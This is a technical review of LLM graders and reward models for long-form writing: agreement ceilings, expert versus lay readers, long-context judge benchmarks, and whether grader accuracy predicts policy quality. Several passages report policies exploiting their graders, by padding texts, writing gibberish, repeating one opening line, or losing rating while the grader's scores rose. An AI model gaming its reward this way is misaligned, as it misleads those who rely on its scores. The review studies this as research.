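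A grader can agree more often with the majority verdict of several readers than with one reader's, because a larger group is less likely to prefer the less popular story by chance.

| Readers per label | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 9 | 90% |

The same happens with ratings. Suppose each rating is a judgement that all raters share plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent. If r is the correlation between two raters, the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance in one rater's scores. Averaging k raters leaves that part alone and divides the remaining variance by k. The highest correlation a grader can reach with the average is then

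√(r / (r + (1 − r)/k))

If the correlation between raters is r = 0.67, the lower HoWToBench figure, the ceiling on a grader's correlation with human scores is 0.82 for one rater and 0.90 for the average of two. If r is only 0.4, the ceiling is 0.63 for one rater and 0.82 for the average of three.

The same grader can appear to agree more or less closely with people depending on how many raters are behind each label. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a judge of images had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.58 with each of four annotators but 0.73 with their majority verdict. Claims that a grader is as good as a person often compare the grader with more raters than the person, which gives it an easier target. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of stories had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three raters, and calls this comparable to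 a human annotator, who reached 0.40 with the median of the other two. A fair test would compare both with the median of the same two raters.

The ceiling also depends on which texts people compare. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. A judge's yes-or-no verdicts were right 93% of the time on those turns. The judge performed worse on turns where the annotators agreed less. Accuracy on a benchmark that drops disputed items, as Liu and colleagues' did, will therefore be higher than a developer should expect on ordinary drafts.

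*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how badly a grader can do on close pairs. The researchers built a judge from Llama and Qwen models and tuned it on rated stories until its scores correlated with people's at 0.65. Raters of those stories had agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but for any number of raters) of about 0.72. The judge and seven student readers then compared 60 pairs of new stories. Each pair had one story by a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one by GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. The readers' alpha was only 0.07, and they chose the reasoning model's story 55% of the time, while the judge chose it in 59 of the 60 pairs.

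Any two of the seven readers agreed on 53.8% of judgements, so even a perfect grader could match one of them at most about 64% of the time. The judge could not have done well here, but its scores did not show that readers were split. Comparing the judge's five versions did not reveal the problem either, because all five tended towards the same verdicts. The judge rated stories with shorter sentences as more engaging, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences, which may help explain what went wrong.

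The low agreement between readers seems to come partly from differences in taste rather than random choice, since individual readers in the study chose the reasoning model's story anywhere from 37% to 80% of the time. Some disagreement also comes from the form of the question. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), which allowed ties, 63% of disagreements were between one person who called a tie and another who picked a side. When both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68.

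### Average readers and experts

More raters help only if they differ at random around a shared judgement. If a pool contains groups with different tastes, its average mostly reflects the largest group. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found such a split between 28 experts, mostly from leading American creative-writing programmes, and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared pairs of passages of up to 450 words, one by a trained writer and one by a 2024 model, both imitating a well-known author, without knowing who had written which.

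When the models worked from a prompt alone, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers chose the model's passage as better written in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. The experts agreed with each other more (kappa 0.41) than the general readers did (0.08). In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), general readers mostly cited flow and clarity as reasons for their choices, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how particular devices served the meaning.

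The experts had also written the human passages. None judged their own, but their verdicts may partly reflect a preference for a style that writing programmes teach. Still, they preferred machine prose 58% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works. The general readers preferred it 70% of the time.

Suppose 90 general readers and 10 experts compare a model's passage with another passage. If 52 of the general readers and 2 of the experts prefer the model's passage, it wins by 54 to 46. A grader trained on that label learns to pick the passage that eight of the ten experts think is worse. Adding more readers in the same proportions would make the label more certain but no more useful to a literary publisher.

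A developer who wants expert judgement can train a grader on it directly. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,000 model-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, and assumed that each edited version was better. Their best grader reached 74% on the five public tests that Fein and colleagues later used, where GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did little better than guessing. Nine experienced writers agreed with the grader's preferences 66% of the time, or 72% when its two scores were more than a point apart. But the training paragraphs had only 150 to 400 words, so the grader could not learn from them how a long work is structured. Careful readers also produce different labels when they are given different instructions. The grader's scores had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.15 with the labels in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), where annotators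 marked whether whole texts read like careless machine writing.

### A study that could decide between graders

A developer choosing between a grader trained on votes and a prompted judge should test both on the kind of texts the grader will grade, such as full-length drafts by the current policy. Pairs on which the two graders agree can't show which is better. Running both on a large random sample costs little, so the developer can do that and pay people to read only the pairs on which the graders disagree.

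Suppose two graders disagree on 400 of 1,600 pairs. If readers side with the better grader on 57% of those 400, its accuracy over the whole sample is 3.5 points higher. A study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a smaller one could easily miss it.

Five general readers and five experts would read each pair separately, in random order, with ties allowed. The developer should keep every individual label and give each reader a few pairs twice, to tell inconsistent readers from those with unusual tastes. To compare graders with humans fairly, the developer should compare each reader's choices and each grader's choices with the same target, the majority choice of the other four readers in that group.

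Reading two stories of 3,000 words each takes about 25 minutes, so ten readers for each of 400 pairs would need nearly 1,700 hours in total. A developer who writes for only one of these audiences could halve that time.

If the grader trained on votes does better than the other grader with general readers but worse with experts, neither is better overall, and the developer has to decide whom the texts are for. If the experts agree with each other no more than they would by chance, their labels give no reason to prefer either grader, and the developer can use the cheaper one.

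## Whether grading accuracy survives long inputs and long outputs

The standard tests of graders use short texts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared seven of them and found average response lengths of 94 to 446 tokens, a few paragraphs at most. A grader that does well on these tests may still fail on a 5,000-word report. Researchers have studied this by lengthening either the source that a grader must consult or the text that it must grade.

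### Answers checked against long sources

In October 2025, Tang and colleagues published Long-RewardBench, a test with sources of up to 128,000 tokens. It has 1,000 pairs of answers, plus 900 sets of two, three or four answers to rank. The tasks are answering questions about documents, summarising, learning from examples in the prompt, citing sources, code, mathematics and safety. Half the pairs contain answers from different models. In the other half, one model wrote both answers, and the researchers made one worse by cutting short the source the model was given or padding it with thousands of irrelevant tokens.

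In a preliminary test, four graders judged pairs from questions about a single document and from artificial reasoning problems. With sources under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and the best was right almost every time on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and none was consistently above it at greater lengths. Llama 3.3 70B got none of the reasoning pairs right at 128,000 tokens.

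Tang and colleagues read the graders' outputs and found two common failures. In some outputs, the grader ignored the required format or the source. In others, its explanation favoured one answer and its verdict favoured the other. Two standard ways of extending a model's input length, rescaling how it represents word positions and fine-tuning it on long texts, improved one grader's results on long sources but worsened them on short ones.

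### Judging the key passages, then padding the source

The main obstacle to training a grader on long sources is getting reliable labels, because even strong models judge unreliably when they have to read 128,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore ask a strong model for a verdict and an explanation based only on the passages that matter for the question. They then put discarded passages back until the source reaches the target length, and train the grader to reach the same verdict from this longer source. Including ordinary short examples in the same training run helps the grader keep its skill on short texts.

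The next stage of training deals with explanations that contradict verdicts. Several strong reward models score each answer in a pair separately and explain their scores. The scores on which most of them agree decide which answer is better. An explanation behind the agreed scores becomes the good example, and explanations behind outlying scores become the bad ones. Let g be the average log probability per token that the grader assigns to the good example, and b the same average for two bad ones. The loss is

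loss = ln(1 + e^(2.5 − 0.5(g − b)))

The loss is 2.13 when g exceeds b by 1 and 1.31 when it exceeds b by 3, so training widens the gap. Averaging per token stops the grader from favouring an explanation just because it is short. The two stages together take at most 36 hours on eight GPUs.

The method raised the scores of all four models in the main comparison. The table compares the best of them with two much larger models that did not have this training. The figures for pairs are averages across the seven tasks, weighted by the number of pairs in each task.

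| Grader | Pairs | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 41% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 61% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 40.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 37.5% |

The training had a cost for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on RewardBench, a test with short texts, fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

### What the Long-RewardBench scores can support

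Part of the gain comes from answering in the right format. Before training, Qwen3-8B was right on 41% of pairs, while random guesses with readable verdicts would have scored 50%. Better formatting could therefore account for 9 of the 20 points the model gained.

The ranking scores are harder to interpret because the appendix and the results table imply different scoring methods. The appendix defines the scores as the share of positions in which the grader's order matches the correct one, so guessing would score 50% for two answers, 33% for three and 25% for four. The results table lists chance as 50%, 16.7% and 4.2%, which is right only if the whole order has to match. If the scores follow the appendix, guessing would average 43.4% over the whole benchmark, and the best trained grader scored only 43.9%. The rankings look doubtful under either definition. Ordering two answers is the same task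 as choosing the better one, yet no grader got more than 39.1% of the two-answer sets right, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Another weakness is that Tang and colleagues derived their preference labels from automatic measures, such as ROUGE-L for summaries. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, and in HoWToBench it had almost no correlation with experts' ratings when models wrote from an outline. The labels are more believable for pairs in which one answer came from a damaged source, since that answer probably is worse.

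The results by length, which cover pairs only, don't show a general decline:

| Grader | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 53.9% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 60.3% | 55.5% | 64.7% | 87.0% |

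Several graders did much better at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000, probably because the mix of tasks changes with length. At 4,000 tokens, 60% of the benchmark's items are about summaries or safety, while at 128,000, 45% are questions about a single document and none are about safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 65.4% of question pairs but only 37.9% of safety pairs, so this change alone would raise its average. Llama 3.3 70B's 74.9% shows that the collapse at 4,000 tokens in the preliminary test did not extend to every task. Gemma 2's zeros almost certainly mean it gave no usable verdicts.

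Comparisons within one length are safer, since every grader was tested on the same items. At 128,000 tokens, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 25.2% to 87.0%, a much larger gain than good formatting and guesswork could produce. There is also some evidence that doesn't depend on the benchmark's labels. Tang and colleagues had another of their trained graders choose between two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, then fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers. The model improved on LongBench, a separate long-context benchmark, whereas answers chosen by an ordinary short-text reward model were not useful training data.

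### Newer models and long sources

The graders in Long-RewardBench date from 2025 or earlier. The same group tested newer ones in January in *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which covers systems that read a long text in pieces and keep running notes. A grader sees the original text (8,000 to 128,000 tokens), two sets of notes and the results they led to, and picks the better set. Over 2,400 items, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 74.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 71.6%. Newer small models also beat older, larger ones. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 52.4% and Qwen2.5-7B 38.2%, though unreadable verdicts again counted as errors, so formatting may explain some of that difference.

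In the reasoning tasks, both leading models were right about 90% of the time when one set of notes lacked crucial information. When one set contained added irrelevant material, they were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. This weakness matters for long writing too, because policies learn to pad their texts. Most of the open models tested for consistency also became unreliable beyond 32,000 tokens when the two candidates swapped places.

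*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that showing the grader only the answer, to keep the input short, would lose too much. On each of eleven sets of factual claims, a judge that could read the source document did better than one that saw only the claim. The method for labelling Long-RewardBench's training data suggests a better way to shorten the input, which is to give the grader only the relevant passages. This works for a factual question whose answer is in two paragraphs, but not for judging whether a summary of a novel has the right emphasis, because every chapter is relevant.

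### When the graded text is long

Huang and colleagues published Long-form RewardBench in March 2026. It has five parts: question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. They report 1,816 items, although the counts they list for the parts add up to 1,584. In the first four parts, the grader picks the best of four responses, and in mathematics it chooses between a correct and an incorrect solution.

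Only the mathematics labels rest on an objective check. For the other parts, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each request and scored the responses. The researchers took one response as the correct choice and three lower-scoring ones as its rivals. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the chosen response with each rival, and the researchers kept the item only if the chosen response clearly won every time. No human readers took part. Chen and colleagues object that such labels are circular. However, GPT-4o matched the final labels only 60.9% of the time, so helping to produce them did not guarantee a high score.

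The best graders of the two types scored almost the same. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier with only 3 billion parameters, came first with 74.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6%, Claude Opus 4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama classifier both scored 74.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The two types differed more within individual subjects. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 90.2% of the time and most classifiers about 70%, presumably because a model that writes out its reasoning can check the steps. Without mathematics, the Llama classifier would lead GPT-4.1 by about 75% to 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would drop to 67%.

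The prompted judges reached these scores by choosing among the responses side by side. Their accuracy dropped when they scored each response alone, largely because of ties, and the drop extended beyond the writing tasks. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4.1 fell to 53.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 40.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 36.7%. When three generative reward models scored responses singly, between 47% and 74% of their outputs were invalid. Huang and colleagues suggest that training had fitted these models too closely to choosing between two texts.

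### Errors planted at different depths

Longer texts usually differ from shorter ones in other ways, such as subject and difficulty. To isolate the effect of length, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write responses to 100 requests at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each response, inserting a false statement or harmful phrase into one and a true or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other, so that graders could not identify the faulty copy just by noticing an insertion. A grader was right if it preferred the copy without the false or harmful text.

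The texts came in eight lengths, with one insertion point per thousand tokens, which gives 36 points per request. With 100 requests and two kinds of error, that makes 7,200 pairs. Huang and colleagues report the same total, so each pair apparently contained a single error. An error in the longest texts therefore had about eight times as much error-free text around it as one in the shortest.

GPT-4o, the prompted judge, did well on texts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally declined as the texts grew longer. It caught errors near the beginning or end more often than errors in the middle, a pattern researchers had already seen when language models search long documents for facts. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier from 2024 was much less sensitive to length and did best when the error came near the end.

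Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier's training caused this pattern. Both texts in a training pair follow the same prompt, so they differ only later in the input, and the network may learn to give that part more weight. Another possible cause is that these classifiers usually compute their score from the network's state at the last token. In either case, a classifier may give too much weight to a strong ending and too little to a weak opening, which would matter a great deal when grading a story.

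The test covers only one grader of each type, both from 2024, so the patterns may not hold for all classifiers or for current judges. GPT-4o also wrote the false statements it later had to detect, and planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, found that the same judge scored 0.939 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians curated.

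An inserted error is also confined to one sentence, whereas many faults of long texts have no single location. A report may omit the strongest objection to its conclusion, or a character who dies in chapter two may be alive in chapter nine. In the clinical study, the best judges detected only 25% to 37% of missing facts. A grader could pass Huang and colleagues' test by checking each sentence and still be unable to tell whether a text is coherent as a whole.

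### Whether the training texts need to be long

Most preference data consists of short texts, so developers would benefit if graders trained on them could also judge long ones. Huang and colleagues built 30,000 training pairs with the same labelling method and divided them into four groups by length. They trained classifiers and generative reward models on each group and tested them all on Long-form RewardBench. The classifiers did about equally well whichever group they were trained on. The generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts, and those built on Qwen did much better than those built on Llama.

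Results on long sources support the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues' long-source training raised the accuracy of two strong classifiers by only about 2 points, compared with 5 to 16 points for generative reward models. They note that the classifiers already scored well and that the training set was small for classifiers. A developer with only short preference data may therefore do better to train a classifier than a generative reward model. However, in Huang and colleagues' experiment, models labelled both the training pairs and most of the test, so the stable accuracy does not show that a classifier trained on short stories can judge the structure of a novella as readers would.

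### Why two benchmarks rank the graders differently

Classifiers performed about as well as prompted judges on Long-form RewardBench but much worse on the research reports of Liu and colleagues. The table compares the five graders that were tested on both, using the same task of picking the best of four texts.

| Grader | Type | Writing, Long-form RewardBench | Reports, DeepResearch RewardBench |
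|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | Classifier | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Skywork V2, 3B | Classifier | 78.6% | 66.7% |
| Skywork V2, 8B | Classifier | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 78.1% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 72.2% | 81.3% |

The benchmarks disagree partly because of the mix of formats, since the prompted judges' overall lead on reports depends heavily on pairs and sets of three. There are also so few sets of four reports that each figure in the last column has a margin of error of roughly 13 to 17 points.

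Length probably explains more. Liu and colleagues matched the lengths of the reports in each set to within 10%. Huang and colleagues did not match lengths, and their chosen responses are longer on average in every part of the benchmark, by 33% in writing, 44% in question answering and 55% in answers based on retrieved documents. They argue that detail is a virtue in long answers, which is often true, but a grader that simply scored longer texts higher would gain from this on their benchmark and not on Liu and colleagues'. This is a realistic concern for classifiers, because the LitBench graders learned to pick the longer story when their training data was not balanced for length.

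The competing responses were also easier to tell apart on Long-form RewardBench. Many of its chosen responses came from leading commercial models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models, so a classifier could do well by recognising the polish of a stronger model. Liu and colleagues drew many of their reports from leading research agents and removed sets with wide gaps in quality, so recognising polish would have helped less there.

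Finally, the classifiers' training texts resemble chat and ordinary writing more than research reports. The labels may also have favoured different things, since experts wrote some of Liu and colleagues' rubrics, while GPT-4o wrote Huang and colleagues' criteria. Because the benchmarks differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from their results how much each difference matters. A simple first check would be to rescore Long-form RewardBench using only the sets in which the chosen response is no longer than its rivals. If the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply on those sets and the prompted judges' accuracy did not, length would be the likely explanation.

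### Longer texts with expert labels

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, LongJudgeBench, uses expert judgements instead of machine-made labels. Its texts average about 9,250 tokens, three times the length of those in Long-form RewardBench, and cover research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long reasoning and clinical reviews. They tested only prompted judges, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, so their results cannot settle how the two types of grader compare.

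The results were poor. With plain instructions, the best judge, GLM-5.1, averaged 60.9%. The highest average under any conditions was 67.4%, from Qwen3-Max with reference material, but this excludes creative writing, which had no suitable references. GPT-5.2 averaged only 46.1% with plain instructions, below the much smaller Qwen3-32B, so a more capable general model is not always a better grader. Inputs that exceeded a model's limit or triggered a refusal counted as errors, so these figures do not measure judgement alone.

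Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four equal groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges. Accuracy did not simply fall as length increased.

| Kind of text | Accuracy as length increased |
|---|---|
| Research reports with original layout | Generally fell |
| Scientific surveys | Generally fell |
| Long reasoning | Generally fell |
| Research reports in plain text | Highest in the second-shortest group |
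| Creative writing | No decline, and a rise for some judges |
| Clinical reviews | No clear pattern |

Some of the declines may be due to difficulty, since harder problems tend to produce longer solutions. The rise for creative writing is also hard to attribute to length alone, since longer stories might differ more clearly in quality or give a judge more evidence.

Length can mislead a judge. In one example, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, consisted mostly of general software instructions, and dealt with the uncertain orientation in a few sentences. Qwen3-Max, the judge, gave it 9.26, whereas the human score was 5.87. The judge's score evidently reflected the response's breadth and not whether it answered the question.

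### Judging long reasoning

Reasoning is a special case of long output, because one bad step can invalidate everything after it. A grader can avoid checking the steps by comparing the final answer with a known one. In Chen and colleagues' reasoning task, giving the judges reference material raised their average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. Such material is useful for marking mathematics, but the result is weak evidence about whether a judge can follow an argument whose conclusion nobody has checked.

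Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LRBench and Judge-R1*, therefore looked at the reasoning itself. LRBench has over 100,000 examples from medicine, law and academic review, annotated for violations of six principles: correct logic, consistent facts, fairness, grounding in the source, helpfulness and harmlessness. Leading judges had difficulty with subtle errors in long contexts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Judge-R1, which searches over several turns before giving a verdict. It did better than single-turn judges in all three fields and on all six principles. Searching may help because the judge can look for evidence on a particular point instead of relying on one reading of the whole text.

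Long explanations can also make a judge less accurate. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they could read the reasoning behind them. Stronger judges were more selective, and some became more accurate. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), from Amazon, combined several open-weight models, which gave separate verdicts, discussed them and reached a consensus. The group identified faulty reasoning better than individual frontier models did, at 8% to 16% of the cost. Both results suggest that automatic grading of long texts can do better than a single reading by a single judge, though neither shows that the same methods would work for prose.

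### A test that separates length from everything else

To find out whether length itself harms grading, researchers would need to show graders the same fault in texts of different lengths. They could start with 300 finished stories and reports of about 12,000 words each. Editors would add to each one a fault of a kind they had found in real drafts: a wrong detail, a contradiction between two passages, or a question raised and then dropped. They would then cut the sound and faulty versions to matching excerpts of 4,000 and 1,000 words, keeping the fault in the faulty ones. With 300 pairs at each length, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%.

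Classifiers, generative reward models and current prompted judges would all grade the same pairs. The prompted judges would both score each text alone and compare the two in both orders. Researchers would report unreadable verdicts separately and count a tie as half right. They would also vary the position of the fault, so that they would not mistake a grader that favours endings for one that can read long texts.

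People need to take the test too, because if careful readers also miss a contradiction between passages 10,000 words apart, a grader that misses it is no worse than they are. Zhao and colleagues warn that human annotators may miss subtle flaws in long reasoning, and the clinical study cites physicians who, without the source, caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions.

This experiment would measure the effect of length, but real drafts differ in many ways at once, and only readers' preferences between complete drafts can show which type of grader is better for them. If classifiers stayed accurate on single wrong details but missed contradictions, and prompted judges did the reverse, a developer would have reason to use both. If both types agreed with readers on excerpts but not on whole works, the developer would still need people to read the whole works.

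## Whether a more accurate grader is a better training target

Developers who need a grader for training usually compare candidates on a fixed set of labelled texts and choose the most accurate. This assumes that the grader that best predicts preferences between existing texts will also train the best policy. Jia and colleagues' classifier matched human judgements more often than the other grader, but the policy trained with it learned to write gibberish. This was a counterexample, though the two training runs also differed in other ways. Other researchers have tested the assumption with more graders and better-controlled comparisons.

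The assumption that a more accurate grader is more useful holds up fairly well for choosing among drafts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly with success at best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, a high benchmark score helped but was not enough, because results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of models. There is also an exception for selection in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of image captions, where retraining a grader on the policy's own checked outputs made it better at picking captions but less accurate on the benchmark.

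### Graders that reason and graders that only answer

Raychev and colleagues published the largest test on stories in October 2026. They used a 32-billion-parameter reference grader, which agrees with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out LitBench pairs, to relabel about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. They trained smaller graders, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels, then used these graders to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. All the models were from the Qwen3 family. They measured a grader's accuracy by its agreement with the reference grader on another 1,000 pairs of human-written stories.

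The policies learned from the grader's choices between pairs of their own new stories, by a method called online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). Let w be the logarithm of the winner's probability under the policy divided by its probability under a frozen reference policy, and l the same quantity for the loser. The loss is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−β(w − l)))

If the policy matches the frozen one, w and l are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.02, the usual setting in this study, the loss falls to 0.47 when the winner becomes more probable (w = 10) and the loser less probable (l = −15).

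Raychev and colleagues saved a sample of the policy's stories every ten steps. They used the reference grader to compare samples and fitted Elo ratings to the results. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a different scale, on which a 100-point lead implies a 64% chance of winning and a 400-point lead implies odds of 10 to 1.

Graders that reasoned before answering were more accurate than direct graders at every size, but training with them usually gave worse results. The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was when it was trained with the direct grader.

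| Policy size | Grader size | Lead with the direct grader | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the direct grader produced the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings, and the average lead across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with direct graders also lost less of their gains, falling an average of 60 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 130 for the others. The intervals account for random variation in the matches but not in training. Each policy comes from a single run, so some of these leads might shrink or disappear if the training were repeated.

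Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a grader. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader every 50 steps as its accuracy, measured against a reference grader, rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better-rated policy than the final checkpoint did. If the two checkpoints' disagreements with the reference grader are independent of that grader's own errors, they would match about 67% and 69% of the Reddit votes, a gap of about 2 percentage points rather than 3.

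A much more accurate grader did produce a better policy, but the advantage did not last. Training the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader raised its accuracy by more than 20 points. The policy trained with it peaked at a rating of 803, compared with 542 for a policy trained with the same model without grader training. Between steps 320 and 460, the first policy's rating fell from 803 to 501, while the grader that trained it gave it higher and higher scores. Gao and colleagues described this pattern of rise and fall in 2022.

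Increasing the size of a direct grader helped even when it was already larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the average of the five best ratings was 1,467 with a direct grader of the same size, 1,513 with one of 8 billion and 1,630 with one of 14 billion. But among reasoning graders, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

### How far to trust the story ratings

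The ratings show which policies the reference grader preferred, and no people judged the final stories. Raychev and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best-rated outputs from two of the settings. It chose the stories from the direct graders' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 42% to 63%), whereas the reference grader's ratings for those settings imply about 60 wins in 80. Qwen3-235B's choices therefore show at most a much smaller advantage, so a good part of the gain may be specific to the reference grader.

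One possible reason is that the reference grader shares a bias with the direct graders, since it also answers directly and comes from the same model family. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuned graders may revert to their base models' preferences on unfamiliar text.

Repetition in the stories is another reason for caution. When the policy and the grader both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the outputs from the direct grader's best-rated policy had the same opening line. An editor reading a batch would notice this at once, but the reference grader was given only two stories at a time and could not penalise a pattern that runs through hundreds of them.

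The direct and reasoning graders also differed in how they were trained. The direct graders learned by imitating correct verdicts and the reasoning graders by reinforcement learning, so either the training method or the reasoning could explain the result. The software limited each story to at most 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words, so the study did not test novellas.

These limits leave the ranking of the two formats uncertain. The evidence is stronger for the narrower finding that agreement with the reference grader on human stories did not predict which trained policies that grader rated higher.

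### Why equal error rates can have unequal effects

The DPO loss partly explains this. If a grader picks the wrong winner, the update changes by β times the gradient of w − l, however confident the policy already was. That gradient depends on the two stories, so a mistake on one pair can do much more damage than a mistake on another. Errors can also add up. Suppose two graders both score 80% on a fixed test, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other is wrong whenever a story ends with a moral. The random mistakes largely cancel over thousands of updates, while the second grader's mistakes all push the policy towards moralising.

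Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some reward errors are harmless and others help. They analyse policy-gradient training, a family of methods that raises the probability of texts with above-average rewards. In a simplified version of their model, the push on a text equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Errors on texts that the policy almost never writes therefore have little effect. Errors that give a poor text the wrong low score usually have little effect too, because training still makes that text less likely.

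The helpful errors involve mediocre texts. Suppose a policy writes an excellent story 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and a bad one 79% of the time, and the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. The rewards come from one of Shang and colleagues' experiments, but the probabilities are invented.

| Story | Push with true rewards | Push if mediocre stories wrongly get −1 |
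|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 | 0.20 × −0.02 = −0.004 |

With accurate rewards, training pushes the policy towards mediocre stories about 17 times as strongly as towards excellent ones, and the policy can get stuck writing mediocre ones. A grader that wrongly scores mediocre stories as bad prevents this and lets the policy reach excellent ones sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if excellent texts are rare enough at the start of training.

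They also trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the reference. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was weak and in some settings negative. Ignoring errors in which every rejected text scored below the policy's current average usually made accuracy a better predictor of improvement. Even then the correlation stayed below 0.4, so the theory explains only part of the gap.

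### Finer scores in medicine and science

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, looked for the same gap in open-ended medical and scientific questions. They used prompted judges with rubrics, so they could change how a judge reported its verdicts without changing the judge. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and tested each policy on two sets of questions. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the final answers.

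Zhang and colleagues compared two ways for a judge to grade each criterion, marking it true or false and rating it from 0 to 10. They measured accuracy by checking the judge's verdicts against the combined verdicts of three stronger models.

| Judge used in training | Effect of ratings on accuracy | Tests on which ratings trained the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Rose in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |
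| GPT-OSS-20B | Fell in all 4 settings | 7 of 8 |

Accuracy and usefulness mostly moved in opposite directions. However, Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses on the 0-to-10 scale, so the two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable. The differences between policies were also small. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings added about one point out of 100 on average, and the largest gain was from 55.7 to 58.9. The eight tests cover only four pairs of trained policies, so a result of seven out of eight is weaker evidence than it sounds.

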